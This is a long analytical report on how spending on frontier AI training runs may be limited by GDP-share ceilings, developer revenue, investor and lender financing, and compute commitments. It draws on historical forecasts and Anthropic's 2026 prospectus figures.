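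Their estimate for a single future model was much better than their trend line. They assumed that GPT-4 would be a hundred times larger than GPT-3 and applied OpenAI's published equations relating a model's size to its training compute. They estimated that training GPT-4 would take 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. The compute figure was twice what Epoch AI later estimated, and the dollar figure was perhaps two or three times the cost at rental prices.

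Lennart Heim, who worked on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, also compared the cost of a training run with US GDP, but he used a longer and slower trend. He warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of training one frontier model could theoretically exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s, according to Meyer (2024) in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*. Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI and Heim's co-author on a 2022 study of compute trends, told Meyer that compute was growing 4× a year and efficiency 1.3×, so costs were roughly tripling each year.

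Those rates give the same date as Heim's. A cost of $40 million in early 2023 that triples every year passes $30 trillion after ln(750,000) / ln(3) ≈ 12.3 years, in 2035. It passes 1% of GDP about four years earlier. Heim told Meyer that even a run at that price would need to produce a very capable model.

Heim's date is still in the future, but the first years of the trend can be checked against estimates of actual costs. Tripling every year from GPT-4's $40 million would have produced a $1.9 billion run by September 2026. Astra's estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion implies growth of 2.1× to 2.5× a year since GPT-4. The true rate may be lower, because Astra's figure uses rental prices and GPT-4's is an amortised cost. At 2.4× a year from Astra's cost, a run would match US GDP around 2038 or 2039. Sevilla gave Meyer a median projection of $140 billion for the most expensive run in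 2030, and called it a naive extrapolation. Costs would have to more than triple every year to reach that from $1 billion.

### Cotra's share of GDP

Carey, Lohn and Musser used their ceilings to show that a trend had to end. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used one as an input to a forecast. Her report on "biological anchors" estimated when someone would be able to afford enough compute to train transformative AI. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she defined this as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution, and more specifically as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. Her model compared the compute that such a system might need, estimated partly from the human brain and from evolution, with the compute that a payer could buy:

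affordable compute = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar

Hadshar's comparison, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, gives Cotra's spending assumptions in detail. She assumed that the most expensive training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion in compute. Spending would then double every two to two and a half years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, and after that it would grow with GDP, at 3% a year. She based the cap on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

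Cotra based the doubling time on what a company might afford in 2040. The leading technology companies held $50–100 billion in cash and had market values about ten times that. She thought they could borrow up to half their market value and would be larger by 2040 if AI kept improving, so one of them might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to build a transformative model. The final run would cost between a tenth and a half of the project's budget, or around $100 billion. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years means doubling every 2.3 years.

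One per cent of US GDP would be about $262 billion in 2025 if GDP grew 3% a year from its 2021 level. If spending doubles every two years, or grows 1.41× a year, the formula for a moving ceiling gives ln(262) / ln(1.41/1.03), or just under 18 years, so spending would reach the cap in about 2043. If spending doubles every two and a half years, the date is about 2047. Cotra expected the doubling time to lengthen as spending approached the cap, so spending in her model would reach it later still.

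In August 2022 she published a revision. She now thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was a little less likely, because a market downturn had hit technology companies hard. But she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

Her figure for 2025 was slightly too high. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the most expensive known run of that year, cost $490 million, and the top estimate for Astra reached $1 billion a year later. Her guesses for earlier years were further off. In 2020 she thought it quite likely that someone would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of that year and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021, when the known record was about $2 million. She was counting unreleased models, which outsiders can rarely check, but the gap is large.

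In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on existential risk about AI spending, among other subjects. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster expected the largest experiment by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and that the group's forecasts for later years implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years. At that pace, it would take more than a century for a run to cost 1% of today's GDP. The forecasters argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that major companies were cutting back, and that a shortage of data would keep language models small. One team cited an article from AI Impacts, the website that had published Carey's analysis, to argue that recent growth could not continue.

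Training GPT-4, in the same year as the tournament, had already cost more than the median forecast for 2024. GPT-4.5's training run, which probably took place in 2024, cost about eleven times that forecast. Hadshar notes that the low forecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs, while the higher ones assumed that costs would rise quickly towards the size of company budgets or past megaprojects. Over these few years, forecasts based on what a payer could afford were much closer than those based on current spending.

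Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog review of Cotra's forecast, judged her "pretty close" on willingness to spend and on the price of compute. It attributes her main error to algorithms, which she expected to improve about 30% a year and which have improved about 200%. The verdict on spending fits her starting level better than her growth rate, which she put at 1.3× to 1.4× a year from 2025. From Grok 4 to Astra, record spending stayed flat or grew by up to 1.8× a year, depending on which estimate for Astra is right. That range is too wide to judge her growth rate yet, and her 1% cap has not been tested.

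Epoch AI borrowed Cotra's cap in its 2023 forecast, where 1% of GDP came to $233 billion. The forecast gives four dates for reaching that ceiling:

| Starting point | Growth per year | Year the cost reaches $233 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva, $3.3 million in mid-2022 | 3.1× (trend for all 124 models) | 2032 |
| $200 million in 2025 | 2.0× (the analyst's own impression) | 2036 |
| $380 million in 2025 | 1.6× (after weighing other evidence) | 2040 |
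| Minerva, $3.3 million in mid-2022 | 1.6× (trend for 25 large-scale models) | 2047 |

The first and last rows use the same ceiling and starting cost, so the fifteen-year difference comes entirely from the choice of models used to measure growth. Epoch AI's preferred forecast was 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. The $380 million predicted in that row was very close to the cost of GPT-4.5, about $390 million. The growth rate of 1.6× a year is more doubtful, since costs rose faster than that from GPT-4 to Astra whichever estimates are used.

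### The calculation with 2026 inputs

One per cent of US GDP is now about $300 billion. Suppose, as the upper estimate for Astra suggests, that the largest run has an amortised cost of $1 billion and that this grows 2.4× a year. It then reaches the ceiling in:

T = ln(300 / 1) / ln(2.4) ≈ 6.5 years

Now suppose the relevant cost is the price of the cluster. Developers were building clusters worth about $10 billion in May 2025, and a year's growth at the historical rate would make that $25 billion. With growth of 2.35× a year, slightly under the historical 2.5×, the answer is:

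T = ln(300 / 25) / ln(2.35) ≈ 2.9 years

The ceiling is the same, and the two growth rates are almost the same, but the dates are 2033 and 2029. Other reasonable inputs fall between them:

| Cost measured | Starting cost | Growth per year | Years to $300 billion | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the run | $1 billion | 2.4× | 6.5 | 2033 |
| Amortised cost, 100-day run on a $25 billion cluster | $2.2 billion | 2.4× | 5.6 | 2032 |
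| Amortised cost of the run | $1 billion | 3.5× | 4.6 | 2031 |
| Cluster, at Astra's estimated size | $11 billion | 2.35× | 3.9 | 2030 |
| Cluster | $25 billion | 2.35× | 2.9 | 2029 |

The starting cost explains nearly all of the difference between the top and bottom rows. A $25 billion cluster costs 25 times as much as a $1 billion run. Costs that grow 2.4× a year take ln(25) / ln(2.4), or 3.7 years, to rise 25-fold, so a calculation that starts from the cluster price reaches the budget that much sooner.

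Part of the difference disappears when both costs are for the same run. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues assume, a run that used up $1 billion of a new $25 billion cluster would last only about 45 days. A 100-day run would use up $2.2 billion, which would narrow the gap between the two measures from 3.6 years to 2.7. The $25 billion cluster is also larger than any known to have trained a released model. Astra's chips and the data centre to house them would cost about $11 billion.

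The choice of measure mattered less in Carey's calculation because he had costs growing much faster. GPT-4 cost $40 million amortised and $800 million to acquire, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put its training cost at "more than" $100 million, as Meyer reports. Confusing the highest of these figures with the lowest is a twentyfold error, which would shift the date by 1.5 to 1.8 years at Carey's growth rates and by 3.4 years at 2.4× a year. The shift equals the time costs take to grow by the same factor, so it is longer when growth is slower. Growth in the ceiling matters much less. If GDP grows 3% a year, the amortised date is about three months later and the cluster date about one month later.

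Amortised cost is the right measure for a developer that rents its cluster, and acquisition cost is right for one that has to buy it. The forecasts by Carey, Cotra, and Lohn and Musser all compared a spending ceiling with something like the cost of using the hardware, which gives later dates than acquisition cost does.

That comparison leaves out the full price of the cluster. If a 100-day run accounts for about 9% of its cluster's value, a run with an amortised cost of $300 billion needs a cluster worth about $3.4 trillion, more than a tenth of US GDP. Even a run of 8.6 months, which Epoch AI estimates is the longest worthwhile length, would need a cluster worth $1.3 trillion. A developer could rent such a cluster only if its owner expected other customers to pay for most of it. Without those customers, the earlier dates apply. They are close to the date in *Slowdown After 2028*, which forecasts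 that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.

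## How company revenue sets the training budget

One per cent of GDP is far more than any developer has to spend today. The companies that train the largest models pay for them out of a yearly computing budget, and their customers now cover a growing part of it. The amount that reaches final runs depends on revenue and on three ratios:

final-run spending = revenue × (compute spending / revenue) × (research compute / compute spending) × (final-run spending / research compute)

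Analysts long had to piece these numbers together from leaks and press reports. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, and a week later it added its third-quarter results. Outsiders can now read the first ratio directly from Anthropic's accounts and estimate the second reasonably well.

### From a dollar of revenue to a final run

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in that period, or 55% of revenue, The Indian Express (2026) reported. In the first half of 2025 it spent $2.33 billion, or 201% of revenue. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, which has little to do with its computing budget. Most of the loss was a $72.4 billion accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, which gained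 value as Anthropic did. The operating loss, which reflects the cost of running the business, was $693 million.

Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its computing between research and customers, and describes its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It does report that serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

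The two-thirds figure may still overstate research compute, because staff also use Claude for work other than developing new models, and this use could be large. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026.

There is no figure from Anthropic for the last ratio. Denain and Wu estimate it at about 10% to 23% of research compute for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, and the table applies that range to Anthropic's first half.

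| Step | First half of 2026 | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | $1.00 |
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | $0.55 |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | $0.36 |
| Final runs, at 10–23% of the row above | $0.6–1.4 billion | $0.04–0.08 |

By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of about $40 billion a year. If two-thirds of that went to research, final training runs would get between $2.6 billion and $6.1 billion a year. If internal use cut research to half of the total, they would get between $2 billion and $4.6 billion.

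That money has to pay for every model Anthropic trains in a year, and in 2026 it released several versions each of its Opus and Fable models. One run can still take most of the money. GPT-4.5 accounted for roughly four-fifths of what OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024. If Anthropic spent the same share on its largest run, that run would cost between $1.6 billion and $4.9 billion, more than any known run so far.

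OpenAI's figures give reason to suspect that this range is too high. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Research was on course to receive about $9 billion in 2025, a little over half. At the same proportion, research would receive $27 billion in 2026, and final runs would cost $2.6 billion if they kept their 2024 share of 9.6% of research compute. The unsourced estimate for GPT-6 Astra, $500 million to $1 billion, is only 2–4% of that research budget. The estimate may be too low, and OpenAI may have trained Astra before most of the year's new chips arrived. But final runs may also be getting a smaller share of research compute than in 2024, in which case Anthropic's largest run would cost less than the range suggests.

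A developer that suspended its other research could spend far more on a single run. Two-thirds of $40 billion a year comes to $7.2 billion over 100 days, or about $19 billion over the 8.6 months that Epoch AI considers the longest worthwhile run. These are the largest sums Anthropic could have put into one run at its third-quarter rate of spending without taking chips from customers. No developer is likely to go that far, because it would have to stop the experiments that prepare the next model.

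### Compute spending grows more steadily than revenue

Josh You of Epoch AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. He puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at 3× a year. Anthropic's revenue has grown much less evenly, rising 132%, 144% and 47% quarter over quarter in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026).

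| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

The first row is the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. The shares for the second and third quarters match those in TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

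The two series diverge because Anthropic buys compute long before it knows how much it will sell. It usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Between late 2024 and mid-2025, when its revenue was well under $1 billion a quarter, it would have ordered most of the chips it used in spring 2026. When demand then surged, revenue rose while the compute bill stayed close to plan. Tom's Hardware reports that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

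The 55% in the first half of 2026 is therefore partly due to a forecast that was too low, and it is a poor basis for predicting later budgets. Applying the 201% from a year earlier would have predicted almost four times the actual spending.

The ratio reversed direction in the third quarter, when Anthropic needed more capacity than it had booked and bought $5 billion of it at short notice, about half of its compute bill for the quarter. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), the company said this capacity was significantly more expensive than what it buys under multi-year agreements and was the main reason it returned to an operating loss. The loss also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme, so revenue still roughly covered the cost of running the business. Because part of the 78% increase in the compute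 bill went to higher prices, the number of operations Anthropic could perform rose by less than 78%.

When chips are scarce, a training run also costs a developer sales, because the same chips could be serving customers. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers, and it reported that demand consistently exceeded the compute it had. At that average, the chips for a $1 billion run could have brought in nearly $7 billion of sales. The true loss would be smaller, since extra capacity would probably go to customers who pay less, and cloud companies take a fee on many sales. A developer that stopped training would also soon have an outdated product, and Anthropic told investors that it needs increasingly capable models to attract customers. It kept about two-thirds of its compute away from customers during the shortage, which suggests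 that it expects new models to earn back more than the sales it gives up.

Developers with little revenue depend on it even less. Epoch AI has compared Anthropic's spending with that of MiniMax and Z.ai. Its 2025 figures for Anthropic come from press reports, and it calls them somewhat speculative.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Research compute | Research share of compute | Research compute per dollar of revenue |
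|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | 95% | $6.78 |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | 79% | $2.68 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | 60% | $0.91 |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | at least $5.9 billion | at least 66% | $0.36 |

The last row uses the Tom's Hardware estimate, which includes internal use, so its research share is not strictly comparable with the others. The difference in the last column is much larger. Z.ai spent almost seven dollars on research compute for each dollar it earned, and investors supplied the rest. Revenue is a very poor predictor of the size of such a company's next training run. Anthropic's sales now cover nearly all its spending, so a slowdown in sales would affect its budget much sooner than Z.ai's.

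If Anthropic's compute spending keeps growing 4× a year from $9.9 billion a quarter, it will total about $101 billion over the four quarters after September 2026. Contracts already signed account for roughly $70 billion of that. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) calculates that revenue would total about $200 billion over the same four quarters if it kept growing 47% a quarter, and compute would take half of it. If revenue grew 20% a quarter, which would still double it in a year, the total would be about $110 billion. Compute would then take more than 90% of revenue, and Anthropic would need outside money for most of its other costs.

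### Revenue since 2024

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, which together earn most of the revenue from frontier models.

| Date | Combined run rate | Growth per year to the next date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | 3.1× |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 4.7× |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 7.5× |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | |

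Total revenue rose fiftyfold in just over two and a half years, or about 4.5× a year. Over roughly the same period, the highest known cost of a training run rose 12- to 25-fold, from GPT-4 to Astra. A ceiling set at any fixed share of revenue would therefore have risen faster than the cost of the largest known run. Part of the difference may be due to missing cost estimates for most of the 2026 flagship models.

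Few people expected Anthropic's revenue growth to accelerate in 2026. Before it did, Epoch AI noted that growth rates this high often fall as companies get larger, and that Anthropic might already have slowed from 10× a year to 7×. The Information had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI expected slower growth in 2026 than their recent trends implied. Anthropic then more than tripled its run rate in the first quarter, and by the end of July it had reportedly reached $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI.

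The two companies count revenue differently, however. Many customers buy models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic books the full amount these customers pay and records the cloud company's fee as an expense. OpenAI books only the share that the cloud company passes on. For its models on Microsoft's cloud, that share was historically 20% and has been zero since a renegotiation in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. So $100 spent on Claude through Microsoft adds $100 to Anthropic's revenue, while $100 spent there on OpenAI's models adds nothing to OpenAI's.

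Anthropic made 48% of its sales through cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026, compared with 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Subtracting that amount leaves revenue of $13.6 billion, about a sixth less than Anthropic reported, and raises the share that went to compute from 55% to 66%. The lower figure is a better guide to the training budget because Anthropic cannot spend the fees on chips. The correction has less effect on the industry's growth. Cutting Anthropic's August run rate by a sixth would reduce the combined total from $105 billion to about $94 billion, still more than three times the total at the start of the year.

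Anthropic's more recent revenue, for the third quarter, was $16.96 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year. That is an average over the quarter, so the run rate at the end of September was probably higher. OpenAI has filed only confidentially for its own listing, and no comparable accounts are public.

### A lasting trend or one growth spurt

You and Bye suggest two ways to interpret the acceleration of 2026. It could be a single jump caused by coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision. They say these agents passed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue made a similar jump after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, from $28 million in 2022 to $1 billion a year in 2023, and its growth then slowed to 3× in 2024. If coding agents follow the same path, growth will slow as the companies that want them finish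 adopting them.

Each new level of capability could instead create its own wave of adoption. Coding would be the first large market, followed by markets for agents that carry out long projects or do other office work. Revenue could then keep growing at roughly its 2024 and 2025 rates for as long as models keep improving quickly. The size of the world economy would still limit this growth. You and Bye calculate that frontier AI revenue growing 3× a year would equal today's world economy in about six years, which they do not treat as a reasonable forecast.

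Anthropic's third-quarter results are weaker evidence for a single jump than they first appear. Growth fell by two-thirds to 47% a quarter, and the company warned investors that it would probably slow further, possibly sharply. But 47% a quarter compounds to 4.7× a year, the rate at which the two companies' combined revenue grew in 2025, so growth was slow only compared with the previous two quarters. You and Bye had seen signs of slowing before the results came out. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, though they warn that the dates and amounts are uncertain.

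The cause of the slowdown matters too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blames a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', along with problems over how its Fable model retains data. He also mentions claims that customers use AI less in the summer, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. If he is right, some of the missing revenue went to OpenAI, and the market as a whole slowed less than Anthropic did. Anthropic says demand exceeded its capacity, which suggests a shortage of chips. Its compute spending grew faster than its revenue that quarter, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but much of the extra spending went on expensive short-term capacity, and some of the new chips may have gone to research.

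Anthropic's revenue growth has come mostly from customers who were already paying a year earlier. The company reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, meaning that customers who spent $100 a year ago now spend about $900. Its total twelve-month revenue rose about thirteenfold over the same period. If the retention rate covers all customers, those who were already paying a year ago account for roughly two-thirds of current revenue. Their increased spending could reflect the use of coding agents, which use far more computing than a person asking questions. It could also reflect a lasting trend in which each better model takes on more of a customer's work.

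Such revenue can also shrink quickly. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and many of them can cut their spending without breaking a contract. But Anthropic became less dependent on its largest customers, as those outside the top five provided 79% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 64% in the first.

How soon the cost of a training run reaches a revenue-based ceiling depends on whether revenue keeps growing quickly. Suppose a developer has Anthropic's third-quarter research budget, which could put $7.2 billion into a 100-day run, and its largest run today costs $1 billion. Suppose also that the cost rises 2.5× a year, in line with cluster prices, and that the research budget stays a fixed share of revenue. If revenue grows 3× a year or faster, the cost never reaches the ceiling. If revenue doubles each year, the cost reaches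 it in about nine years. If revenue grows 50% a year, that takes about four years, and at 25%, typical of a mature technology company, about three. A developer that would never give more than half of its research compute to one run would reach its limit in about six years if revenue doubles each year and about two if it grows 25%.

Revenue growth therefore has to slow a lot before it stops the largest training runs from growing. Growth of 3× a year, the rate that followed ChatGPT's first jump in revenue, would still keep the spending ceiling above training costs.

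### Companies that pay for AI from other business

Estimating spending on a final training run from revenue does not work for Google or Meta, because they can pay for training out of advertising and other established businesses. Sales of Gemini, Google's family of models, are a poor guide to what the company could spend on training the next one. Its total computing costs are a poor guide too, because its data centres also serve cloud customers and Google's own products.

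Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had computing power equal to between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in late 2025. The range is wide because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses. Epoch AI estimates about 1.7 million for OpenAI, which has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, so DeepMind may have had much more or much less computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI is similarly unsure about Meta's AI laboratory but thinks it probably did not have the most compute in 2025.

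A company with a large business outside AI can keep funding large runs through a year of poor AI sales, while a developer like Anthropic would need outside money to do so. But the larger company has other reasons to limit its spending. Google rents chips to Anthropic, which has promised it at least $114.5 billion through 2033, so a larger run for Gemini may use capacity that Google could have rented to a rival. Directors also have to justify AI spending to shareholders who bought into a profitable advertising company.

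In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate, in the third quarter of the year. Once it does, these companies can raise their spending faster than their income only by using savings, borrowing or selling shares.

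## Why investors and lenders pay ahead of revenue, and what stops them

AI developers have depended on outside money for much longer than the hyperscalers have. Anthropic lost more than $8 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, but ended the year with $20 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Almazora (2026), *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Investors and lenders had paid for much of its compute before customers did, by buying shares, lending against Anthropic's future payments, and building capacity that Anthropic promised to rent.

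### Share sales and supplier investment

A company never has to repay money it raises by selling shares. Anthropic raised $65 billion this way in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, and in November it listed on Nasdaq. The final offering was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company received about $91.6 billion of the proceeds and existing shareholders received the rest, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Together, the offering and the sale to these companies raised almost $118 billion for roughly 8% of Anthropic, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

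The company already held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Adding the November money gives about $249 billion before fees, ignoring anything the company earned or spent in between. In 2018 Carey thought the US government would spend at most $200 billion on an AI experiment. Eight years later a private developer held more than that, although it had promised suppliers several times as much.

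The seven companies that bought shares privately were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All of them make or rent out parts of the hardware that AI developers use, so some of their money will come back to them as orders. Almazora reports that AMD, for example, agreed earlier to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply computing capacity expected to be worth more than $20 billion. AMD gains a large customer, and Anthropic gets cash to pay part of the bill. But if the customer fails, the supplier loses both the orders and its investment.

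### How lenders finance a developer's chips

Anthropic can also use chips that other companies buy with borrowed money. Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic's building programme describes the largest deal, which covers more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. AI XPV Platform, a company set up for the purpose, borrows from investment funds and banks, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans with interest. The lenders committed $34.5 billion and are paying it out in about 16 stages as the racks arrive.

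| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Protection for lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Repaid before B; Broadcom covers losses |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid before B; Broadcom covers losses |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid last; no support from Broadcom |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it must then cover what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. This support is worth at most the 2.75-percentage-point gap between the A2 and B interest rates, since A2 also has first claim on the money. On $24 billion, that gap comes to $660 million a year, which is small compared with a compute bill of about $40 billion a year. Broadcom's support probably matters more for how much lenders supplied than for the interest they charged,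 since they put only 13% of the money into the part that relied on Anthropic alone.

The buildings' developers raised another $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the space on Anthropic's behalf, and Google absorbs part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders still wanted 7.75% interest on one of these projects, Lake Mariner. Epoch AI's analyst attributes the high rate partly to the risk of construction delays and partly to limits on Google's support.

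Lenders agreed to much of this early in 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged, so the deals are good evidence that lenders will advance tens of billions of dollars against future sales, but weaker evidence that they would advance hundreds of billions. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone call the TPU deal the first of a series that could support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. If later deals had the same prices and terms, 20 gigawatts of chips would need up to $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom could be liable for as much as $580 billion. Epoch AI's conclusion covers only the near term, while The Information's more pessimistic view covers the whole decade. The Information cited McKinsey's projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030 and put the investment required at close to $7 trillion.

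### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $518 billion to $901 billion. Journalists estimated most of them before the company disclosed its own figure.

| Total | Published | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September 2026 | Contracts with six suppliers, from a confidential draft of the prospectus |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
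| Up to $807 billion | 26 October | Commitments and possible spending on different terms |
| $895.4 billion | Early November | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated |

Reuters reported the first total, and Almazora lists its parts. Anthropic owed at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, plus $161.2 billion for Broadcom-related equipment leases. These four add up to about $414 billion, which matches Reuters' statement that Anthropic must pay about 80% of the total whether or not it uses the capacity. The rest was up to $84.5 billion for computing from xAI, most of which Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice, and more than $20 billion from AMD.

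The $567 billion figure comes from Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) sets out its two parts. MarketWatch's $807 billion includes spending that Anthropic may never have to make. According to IBTimes UK, outlets had to calculate the total themselves because Anthropic blacked it out in the prospectus it published on 26 October. Anthropic revealed the total in November, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that it excluded another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments.

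Some of the increase was real. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports that Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion in the September draft to $44.9 billion in October and $47.2 billion in November, and that its minimum commitment to Google rose to $121.3 billion. Anthropic's possible spending on computing from Musk's companies rose to $120.5 billion.

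Some of the $900 billion is uncertain. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, or 24% of the total at the time, depends on conditions or is in contracts that Anthropic could terminate. It doesn't break this figure down, but TNOnline describes one such contract, a $34.9 billion agreement between Anthropic and the cloud company Lambda. Either side may now end it because Lambda did not secure a building lease in time, though Anthropic says it does not currently intend to.

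How much a developer can spend on training depends more on when its commitments fall due than on their total. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the remainder due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's cash after the share sale would cover about 55% of what it owes by the end of 2030, and customers would have to supply the rest.

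Anthropic's customers would have to buy much more than they do now for it to break even. The brokerage Ashika estimates that Anthropic needs to earn $1.20 to $1.25 for each dollar of committed compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026). On commitments of $451.6 billion, that means revenue averaging about $130 billion a year until the end of 2030, nearly twice the rate of the third quarter of 2026. A doubling looks easy if revenue keeps growing more than fourfold a year, as it has been. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, presents the main danger if demand slows as the mismatch between Anthropic's contracts, which bind it for years, and its customers, many of whom can leave at any time.

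These contracts also set a rough limit on future training runs. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, Anthropic's commitments average about $117 billion a year. If two-thirds of that capacity went to research, a 100-day run using all of the research compute would cost $21 billion. A run that costs $1 billion today and grows 2.5× a year would reach that size in about 3.3 years, early in 2030. If the run could use only half of the research compute, it would reach its limit in mid-2029. Anthropic can still sign more contracts, so if it can pay for what it has ordered, these are the earliest dates at which its compute budget would stop the largest run from growing.

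### The hyperscalers run short of cash

Many of the clusters that developers rent belong to hyperscalers, so the hyperscalers' ability to raise money also limits the size of training runs. Epoch AI (2026) expected the capex of the five largest to overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, because capex had been growing about 70% a year since the second quarter of 2023 and cash flow only about 23%. Starting the cash-flow trend at an earlier quarter puts the crossing anywhere between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about one quarter.

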